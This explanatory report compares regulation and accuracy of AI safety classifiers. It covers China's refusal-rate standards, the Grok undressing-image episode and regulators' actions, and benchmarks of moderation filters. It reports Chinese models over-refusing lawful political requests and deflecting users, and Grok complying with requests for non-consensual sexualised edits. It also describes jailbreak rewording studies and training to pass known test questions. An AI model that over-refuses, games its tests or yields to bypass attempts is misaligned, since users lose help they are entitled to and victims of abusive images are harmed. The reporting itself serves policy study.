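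Regnier had already told reporters in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He added that a company's incident report must describe precisely what the company plans to do. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Whistleblowers could reveal that a company had hidden a bad test result, and the threat of a fine makes it riskier to lie to the Commission. Neither would uncover a weakness that the company had missed. To find one, the AI Office would have to attack the classifier or hire someone to do it, and it has had the power to do either since August.

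## What numerical tests does China set for AI filters?

China's technical standards limit the error rates of AI systems, which neither the EU nor any American law does. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. At least 90% of its sampled answers should be free of listed harms. But the companies write the test questions themselves, and much of what they have to suppress is political speech.

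### How the rules fit together

The legal duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 bans content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, and content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, interpret this as requiring both steps before release.

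Filing is now routine. By 31 October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had accepted filings for 1,245 services, and its local offices had registered another 955 applications built on models already filed, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). Neither count includes services that tried to file and failed.

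The government can also act on a system already in use. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report to the regulator. Officials can order corrections by a deadline, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that companies including 360 had made their models more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu cite this as evidence that the regulator gets companies to change their filters.

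Error rates first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee; the Interim Measures contain none. TC260-003 was published in English as SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A provider tests its service against the document, or hires someone to do so, and submits the report when it files. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

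### The numbers and their legal force

The figures are the same in both documents, but their status changed:

| Test or tool | Figure | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers free of all 31 listed risks | At least 90% | Required | Required by the main text |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Required | Reference appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Required | Reference appendix |
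| Question bank for testing answers | At least 2,000 questions | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Two question banks for testing refusals | At least 500 questions each | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Classification models | Cover all 31 risks; no accuracy figure | Required | Reference appendix |

Under the 2024 document, a company that falls short on a recommended item can still report that it fully meets the requirements. If it misses a required rate, it must report that it meets them only partially and explain why. The document does not require the regulator to reject such a filing.

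The 2025 standard looks softer because only the 90% figure remains in the main text. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels the appendix with the other figures as informative, and a catalogue of Chinese standards lists the whole document as "Recommended". A company that scores 94% on the refusal test therefore breaks no law by that alone. But the standard supports the filing system, according to its introduction, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to meet every figure. The translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, question how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

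The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals such as invading their privacy. The last two, which apply to sensitive services such as medicine, are inaccurate answers and useless answers.

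Companies draw the forbidden questions from at least the first two groups, with 20 or more for each of the 17 risks. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. Companies should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

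The 31 risks do not explicitly include hacking or biological weapons, though an examiner could perhaps fit them under national security. Under the 2024 document, providers should pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no test for them, and the 2025 standard omits that passage. China's figures therefore provide little information about the dangers behind the American dispute over Claude Fable 5.

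### The tests mostly measure the model

The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot pass it by putting a strict output classifier on a model that often produces forbidden content. This is a sensible way to make companies train the model itself, but it leaves the output classifier untested. The refusal tests are less clear about whether a block by an input classifier counts as a refusal by the model.

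Providers must check what users type, using keywords, classification models or other means, and must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own. Neither document sets a maximum false positive or false negative rate for the input check, although a filter that wrongly flagged harmless questions could get a user suspended as well as block the questions.

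Classifiers also help mark the test. The company samples at least 1,000 questions for people to mark and at least 1,000 for keywords or classification models to mark, and the model being tested must score at least 90% on each check. Suppose that 15% of its answers are harmful and the classifier marking them misses half. The classifier would record only 7.5% as harmful, and the model would pass that check. Human markers should catch the problem, so the manual check matters more than the classifier check, although the standard treats them equally.

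### What a pass proves

A company can pass with quite a few failures:

| Test | Smallest sample | Failures allowed in the sample | Failures allowed if it tests the smallest full bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 100 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Forbidden questions answered | 300 | 15 | 25 of 500 |
| Permitted questions refused | 300 | 15 | 25 of 500 |

The tests count all wrong answers equally, although fifteen mildly prejudiced remarks might be tolerable and a single answer that helped somebody carry out an attack would not be. They also set no minimum score for each risk. Suppose 20 of the 500 forbidden questions concern terrorism, and a model answers all 20 but refuses everything else. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the terrorism questions, so the model would usually pass despite having no protection against that risk.

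The 5% limit on wrongful refusals applies to permitted questions that are mostly on sensitive subjects, where false positives are more likely than in ordinary traffic. It is therefore more comparable to the 6.7% of harmless security questions that Google DeepMind's probe wrongly flagged, a rate that would narrowly fail, than to the 0.05% of real exchanges that Anthropic's cascade flagged for refusal. The Chinese test does not measure false positives on ordinary traffic, where a 5% rate would produce about 500,000 wrong blocks in ten million exchanges. A company that passes could wrongly block many ordinary exchanges or very few.

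The larger weakness is that providers know the test questions. The standard encourages providers to collect questions that produce harmful answers, train the model on those questions and then test it again. It doesn't prohibit training on the official test questions. A model could therefore learn to refuse 500 particular sentences without learning to recognise the same requests in other words. Monthly updates help only if the new questions are really different, and the standard doesn't specify how many must change.

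Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used an automated program to reword requests for help with authoritarian politics that models had refused, making up to 64 attempts at each. In English, the program got Chinese models to comply in 74.5% of cases. Across the study's ten models, including American ones, how often a model refused requests as first written had almost no relation to how well it resisted rewording. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the requests did not come from any company's filing. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a 95% refusal rate on known wording measures security.

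### How Chinese models handle politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse does not explain all of it. All the Chinese models except DeepSeek date from 2023.

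Liu and colleagues tested the newer Chinese models Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government between versions. In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they were about China, 24% when they were about a foreign country and 28.5% when the place was fictional. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

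The models refused most often when asked to help people organise, and they refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government but involved no organising. These refusals are broader than the censorship earlier research found on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. The models can distinguish criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the plain criticism as not mobilising anyone.

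Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may block too much because letting a forbidden answer through hurts them more than refusing a permitted one. They point out that overblocking also harms the Chinese government, which loses a source of information about what citizens are unhappy with.

Some false positives involve questions that users wouldn't consider political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Models can also give false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM were also in that lower range.

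Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels instead of helping, compared with 2% in English. The standard's refusal tests could easily miss these deflections. If markers counted them as answers, a company could stay below the 5% limit on wrongful refusals while its model withheld what the user asked for.

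It is harder to show that the standard caused any of this. Both studies compare models that differ in training data and design as well as in the laws that apply to them, and neither separates blocks by a classifier from refusals the model learned in training. ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused least of the Chinese models, which fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but it is one model with academic origins. In the newer study, American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country, although they are not subject to Chinese regulation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refuse more questions about Chinese political figures, but not every refusal it counted was censorship, since some came from models that did not recognise the person. Even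 so, government pressure is likely part of the explanation, because the gap on otherwise identical requests is large and matches what Chinese law forbids.

### Judging the test apart from the list

The form of China's test is worth borrowing because it limits both harmful answers and needless refusals, so a company cannot pass by answering everything or refusing everything. It also gives the company a target, which Anthropic lacked in June 2026. A government worried about pathogens could keep the two limits and replace the questions with 500 requests for dangerous laboratory help and 500 harmless requests from working virologists. It would need to add a minimum score for each risk, reworded versions of the questions and an outside examiner.

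The Chinese government says its rules protect national security and the public interest. Some of the bans, such as those on terrorism and invasions of privacy, would be uncontroversial in most countries. But the ban on harming the nation's image protects the government from criticism by its own people. A more accurate classifier, with fewer false negatives, would make that part of the system worse by suppressing more legitimate criticism. The 5% limit on refusals does not protect critics, because it applies only to questions in the permitted bank.

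China's political bans come from Article 4 of the Interim Measures, not from its use of percentages. Opponents of state-set filter rules can still reasonably cite China as a warning, because a regulator that decides which questions a model must refuse can add political ones without changing any error rate. But a statute could limit the forbidden questions to weapons or cyberattacks, and American courts would probably strike down a list aimed at criticism of the government.

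That safeguard works only if someone outside the regulator can see the questions, but a good test also keeps them secret from the company. A government that borrowed the Chinese format would have to hide the questions from developers while letting a court or another independent body check them for political content.

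## What have regulators demanded over AI-made sexual images?

In January 2026, governments in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia pressed Elon Musk's companies to stop the chatbot Grok from editing photographs to undress people. Unlike China's standard, their demands did not specify an acceptable error rate. X tightened Grok's filters within two weeks, but reporters could still get such images afterwards. By early December, neither the British regulator nor the European Commission had decided its case.

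### What Grok produced

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which users of his social network X can call on in public posts. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit other people's photos, often to put a woman in a bikini or remove her clothes, and Grok posted the results as public replies. On 7 January, it was still making sexualised images of well-known women and of minors, according to *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026).

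The most quoted estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It used a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over eleven days to estimate that about 3 million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

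The campaign group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised. It did not look at users' prompts, so its figure of 3 million probably includes some images of consenting adults and some of people who do not exist. The estimate for children depends on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and age is often hard to judge from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images. That number is the middle of the range, although it covers only part of the episode.

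Even on cautious assumptions, the base rate of misuse was far higher than in the earlier examples of weapons and cyberattacks. If only a tenth of the 4.4 million images should have been blocked, a mediocre classifier that caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would have made about two correct blocks for every wrong one. In the illustrative service described earlier, a much more accurate classifier was right about once in 54 blocks. A stricter filter on Grok therefore sacrificed little legitimate use, at least while so many people were using Grok to make images that should have been blocked.

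### What X changed, and whether it worked

X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January the company limited Grok's image-making on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same images.

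On 14 January X said it had changed the filter to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such pictures in places where they are illegal.

The new rule was broad because a classifier cannot detect consent. It can check the words of a request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture, but the picture may look exactly the same whether or not the woman in it agreed to the edit. X therefore blocked these edits regardless of consent, a safety margin of the kind Anthropic uses for biology.

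Nine Reuters reporters tested the change by uploading clothed photos of themselves and each other to Grok and asking for sexualised versions. They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar prompts, so existing technology could block such requests.

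Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had mostly stopped posting such images, but the chatbot still made them in private. Private images can do harm because users can save them and post them elsewhere.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The finding is better evidence of poor removal than of a filter that misses many images, since a picture can stay online long after the filter has improved. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, put the legal risks connected to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market listing.

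### What each authority could do

| Authority | Legal power | First steps | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act duties on illegal content | Contacted X on 5 January; opened a case on 12 January | Open with no findings; narrowed on 14 October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act duties on systemic risk | Opened a case on 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
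| California's attorney general | State laws on deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Opened an investigation on 14 January; sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | Gave xAI five days to show that it was complying |
| India's IT ministry | Power to challenge a platform's immunity for users' posts | Gave X 72 hours on 2 January to report what it had done | X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts |
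| Indonesia | Rules for online services | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored it on 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications law | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored it on 23 January |

The Asian governments acted fastest. Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices, then blocked Grok after concluding from X's replies that the company relied mainly on users to report bad images. This was a criticism of the design, because users can report an image only after someone has made it. Indonesia lifted its block after X sent a letter describing its new measures, but warned that it could block Grok again.

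India then changed its general rules. Since 20 February, platforms that offer tools for making synthetic media have had to use reasonable technical measures, including automated ones, to stop users from making unlawful content such as child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The rule comes close to requiring a classifier, though a court would have to decide which measures are reasonable.

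On paper, Ofcom has the clearest power over filters. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal content, including intimate image abuse. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require specific steps in its final decision, including the use of automated detection. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

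But the Act does not cover much of what a chatbot does. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Act's duties on illegal content cover what users share with each other or find through search, so they don't apply to a picture made in a private chat. Ofcom could therefore act on a picture that reached X but not on one that stayed in the Grok app, where Reuters was still able to generate sexual images.

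The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation the same day into whether xAI, as well as X, built in safeguards against making harmful images from people's personal data. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

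Besides asking for documents, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Such a test can show whether the company's description of its filter is accurate.

The case has so far led to one fix, unrelated to the Grok images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that some pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved their age. X fixed this at once when Ofcom pointed it out. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. Correcting a specific fault was easier than answering a general complaint about safeguards, although an age check is also much simpler than an image classifier.

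The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might argue that it is a separate service.

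The Digital Services Act, like the Online Safety Act, was written mainly for platforms. The European Commission has begun to extend it to chatbots by adding ChatGPT to the list of services with extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

A case about scam adverts suggests what the Commission might eventually demand. On 3 December it told Meta that it should, for instance, verify advertisers and train human reviewers better (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These suggestions are quite specific, but they include no maximum number of missed adverts. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, so it took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

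Two Democratic US attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)). They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Because this consumer-protection argument is about the product's design, the companies cannot answer it simply by showing that they removed images when asked.

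### The EU's ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban, introduced by the Digital Omnibus, applies to companies of all sizes. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

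Under the ban, companies may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such images. They also may not sell a general image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. Whether a product like Grok is legal therefore depends on how well its filter works.

The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. They describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden images. This standard rises as the industry improves. A company whose tool complied with most of Reuters' requests would struggle to meet it because three competitors refused the same requests.

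It is still unclear how many misses are too many. "Reliably prevent" sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce", but neither phrase is tied to a number. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply for at least five weeks before they see the final version. There is also no limit on false positives, so a company could comply by refusing all nudity, including medical drawings and art that the ban expressly does not cover.

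The ban also covers only part of the Grok episode. It applies to pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partial nudity that reveals neither. Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis. X's announced rule against revealing clothing is stricter than the EU ban, and a company could loosen such a rule without breaking the ban.

Legislators argued about how far a company should answer for jailbreaks. Parliament's version in March exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, wanted to shield providers from liability if they took proper precautions and someone else bypassed them, and it worried especially about open-source developers. The final text, a compromise, requires safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass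 them that do not need significant technical changes to the system. A company that learns of misuse must correct it. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the company released the system, which matters for open-weight models because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer's own filter does not help if a site can run the model without it, so regulators have to pursue the site or the companies that help people reach it. The Commission has begun with those companies, asking Apple,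 Google and Meta what they do about nudification apps on their services.

### Australia's standards and America's removal law

Australia had rules on AI-made abuse images before the Grok episode. Since December 2024, an industry standard under its Online Safety Act has required higher-risk image generators to have controls against producing child abuse and pro-terror material. Further codes that took effect in March 2026 require some services, including AI companions, to keep sexual content away from children. The eSafety Commissioner can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

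The commissioner used these rules against a British company whose nudification sites had about 100,000 Australian visits a month, some from schoolchildren. She sent a formal warning in September 2025, and by late November the company had blocked Australian users. This was only a partial success, because users elsewhere gained nothing and the company did not have to build a working filter.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

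The law does not require a company to stop its model from making the image. It helps a victim who finds a picture and reports it, but Grok could make thousands more while the platform dealt with the first. The law also defines intimate images narrowly, so it does not cover most bikini pictures. Removal can also produce false positives, because a platform facing a 48-hour deadline may delete a lawful picture after a mistaken or malicious request. The law gives the person who posted the picture no right to file a counter-notice.

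### Testing when the test material is illegal

Measuring a classifier's false negative rate normally means sending it harmful requests. When the requests are for child abuse images, every miss creates a picture that is a crime to make or possess in most countries, and a more thorough test may produce more of them. US federal law has no general exception for safety testing, so even a careful developer takes a legal risk.

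Developers can run the classifier on written requests with the image generator switched off. This is lawful in more places, but it tests only the input check, not what the model would generate or whether an output classifier would catch it. Matching pictures against digital fingerprints of known abuse images does not solve this problem, because a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file.

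Testing with images of adults is easier, but still difficult. Reuters could run its tests because the reporters used photos of themselves. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-made picture of a woman who does not exist. None rejected it on content grounds, and eight started to generate a nude version without payment. This strongly suggests that the sites had little filtering, but it cannot prove that they would treat a real woman's photo the same way. The article therefore proposes a legal safe harbour for tests that use real photos people have donated.

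In November 2025, the UK government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorise testers of AI models. These could be AI developers or child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. An authorised tester could try to get a model to produce illegal images without committing an offence, provided it met conditions on handling the output. The developer could then repair the filter before release. Previously, outside groups mostly had to wait until criminals had made the images and put them online.

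The scheme allows testing but does not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory, because a developer with a weak filter has the least reason to invite testers. Voluntary tests will tend to cover the more careful companies, but they would still provide error rates that nobody can lawfully measure now.

The EU's ban permits red-teaming to check compliance where a member state's law recognises a defence for people who handle such material legitimately, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another.

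### How the Grok case compares with the June export order

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline about a day after officials heard of the jailbreak. X announced its broader restriction 12 days after India's first letter. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok about two weeks after the images began to spread, and the formal British and European cases have taken more than ten months. Grok's filter changed most in the first two weeks, before any regulator had made a finding, so the threat of a block or fine probably did more to change it than the investigations themselves. Bad publicity and the loss of advertisers may also have contributed.

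The regulators in the Grok case had a stronger legal basis than the Commerce Department, which had to treat a chatbot's answers as exports. Many of the Grok images were plainly illegal to share, and the platform laws were written to deal with illegal content. The regulators' jurisdiction over a standalone chatbot was weaker, so Ofcom published the limits of its power and left xAI out of its case.

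X also had a much clearer problem to fix than Anthropic did. The demand to stop undressing real people was easy to understand, and reporters could check the result with their own photos, whereas Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had found anything dangerous. But Anthropic's fix had a stated block rate of over 99% on the reported technique, and a government body tested it before the controls ended. Indonesia, by contrast, restored Grok based on a letter, four days after Reuters finished a second round of tests in which Grok still complied two times out of three.

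## How accurate are classifiers on ordinary content?

Classifiers make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to defeat them. In a September 2026 test with many hard cases, one filter missed half of the harmful items and another wrongly flagged about one harmless item in eight. The few figures that developers have published for real traffic show much lower rates of wrongly blocked content. Almost nothing is known about how much harmful content classifiers miss on real traffic.

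### One test for many filters

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public test sets into one of about 1,400 items. Each item is a text, such as a request to a chatbot or a statement about an ethnic group, and the filter must either flag it or let it through. About half the items are harmful, so a filter cannot score well by flagging everything. One set includes jailbreak-style prompts, but most of the material is ordinary.

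Hu tested dedicated moderation filters and general-purpose language models prompted to moderate content. The number in most of their names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| System | Type | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 85% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 10% | 19% |
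| ShieldGemma 9B | Dedicated | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Dedicated | 5% | 35% |
| WildGuard 7B | Dedicated | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | Dedicated | 19% | 17% |

The figures for dedicated filters leave out one set, on everyday moral judgements, because those filters were not designed for it.

Llama flagged someone's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo allowed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, perhaps because it contained no slur. Hu calculates that OLMo is still the best of the general models when at most 5% of content is harmful, unless missing harmful content is much worse than flagging harmless content.

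All four dedicated filters had lower false positive rates than the general models, which averaged 33%, but that average falls to about 23% without Llama. ShieldGemma's misses are partly due to its policy, which covers only four types of harm. WildGuard has the best balance of false positives and misses among the four, but its training data overlapped with one of the test sets, as did Aegis's.

The results for general models also depend on the prompt. Hu prompted the models to answer A to flag an item and B to allow it. Swapping the two letters cut Llama's false positive rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 97% to 33%.

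Most of these models date from 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading ones. Their error rates are weak evidence about the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which have different designs and cover a narrower range of dangers.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the items it scores at 0.9 should be harmful. Hu found that all six main general models were overconfident. Llama's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, while the gaps for the dedicated filters ranged from 8 to 18 points.

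Calibration would matter to a regulator setting a common threshold. Suppose it told companies to block any biology request with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. If their classifiers' scores were uncalibrated, a score of 0.2 might mean a 2% chance of harm at one company and 50% at another, so the same rule would produce very different filters.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Hu rescaled each model's scores by a single number, fitted on labelled examples, and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The rescaling didn't change any of the models' decisions, so they missed as many harmful items as before. OLMo was among the best-calibrated general models even though it missed more than half of harmful items.

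A calibrated score also stops being calibrated when the share of harmful content changes. If half the items in a test are harmful, and 90% of the items scoring 0.9 are harmful, then a harmful item is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. On a service where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, an exchange with the same score would have less than a 1% chance of being harmful. A company would have to recalibrate the scores on its own traffic before it could follow the regulator's 20% rule.

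Scores can also help people choose which items to send to human reviewers. When Hu set aside the half of the items that each model was least sure about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

### Specialist subjects

Some requests are harmful in a way that only a specialist would notice. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking how to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. They built a test of 2,275 items in finance, medicine and law, and trained a filter for those subjects, also called ExpGuard. Their measure, F1, combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

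The scores on requests were 93 for ExpGuard, 84 for WildGuard, 71 for Llama Guard 3, 17 for ShieldGemma and 0.5 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The lowest scores probably reflect what the tools are designed to flag more than how well they flag it, because OpenAI's tool is designed to detect things like hate and violence, not misleading accounts.

General filters do not always do worse on specialist material. WildGuard also averaged 84 on six general test sets, while Llama Guard 3 averaged 79 and ShieldGemma 68. WildGuard's clearest weakness was judging medical answers, where it scored 63, compared with 82 for financial ones.

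ExpGuard's lead on requests is less impressive than it looks, because the same automated process produced both the test and ExpGuard's specialist training examples. When the researchers trained it without those examples, its score on requests fell to 85, almost the same as WildGuard's. Some labels are also debatable. One request labelled harmful asks how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which the researchers' explanation says is not always illegal. Team members with banking experience checked the financial labels, but the medical and legal labels are based on agreement among AI models.

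A filter aimed at one field can also block harmless questions in that field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's safeguards cut its score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. If the testers marked blocked questions as wrong, the filter blocked about two in five of them. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter.

### Languages other than English

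In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several filters, including their own, on 3,000 randomly chosen requests from Polish chatbot users. Annotators judged each flagged request against the policy of the filter that flagged it, so a filter was not penalised for having a broad policy.

| Filter | Languages | Requests wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
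| Bielik Guard 0.1B | Polish | 0.6% | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | Polish | 4.7% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Several | 9.3% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Several | 16.5% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 119 | 17.2% | 11% |

The researchers call the first column of results a false positive rate, but its figures are shares of all requests. They would be slightly higher as shares of harmless requests only.

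The multilingual filters did badly, but the test did not include matching English requests, so language may not be the only reason. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless items in Hu's test, even though many of them looked harmful. Those items were in English, and the model is probably less accurate in Polish.

The comparison has no miss rates because annotators read only the requests that at least one filter had flagged. Bielik Guard's low false positive rate may have come with more misses. Its developers changed only the threshold for crime between two versions of the filter. Wrong flags on the Polish requests fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, but in a separate test on 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, misses rose from 30% to 44%.

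Classifiers also miss more harmful content when the typing is untidy. When Wróbel and colleagues altered the accents, capitals, letters and spacing in their test texts, the small filter caught 62% of the harmful content, down from 81%.

### Long conversations and agents

In a long conversation, a user's harmful intent may not be clear from any single message. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model responded safely to 99.3% of single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations on the subject, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish only 69% of the time. This rose to 90% with the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app.

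These scores measure the model's own behaviour, not a classifier's. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, since one bad reply fails a whole conversation. Some conversations were also closer to attacks than to ordinary use, because another AI model played the user and followed tactics written by Anthropic's experts.

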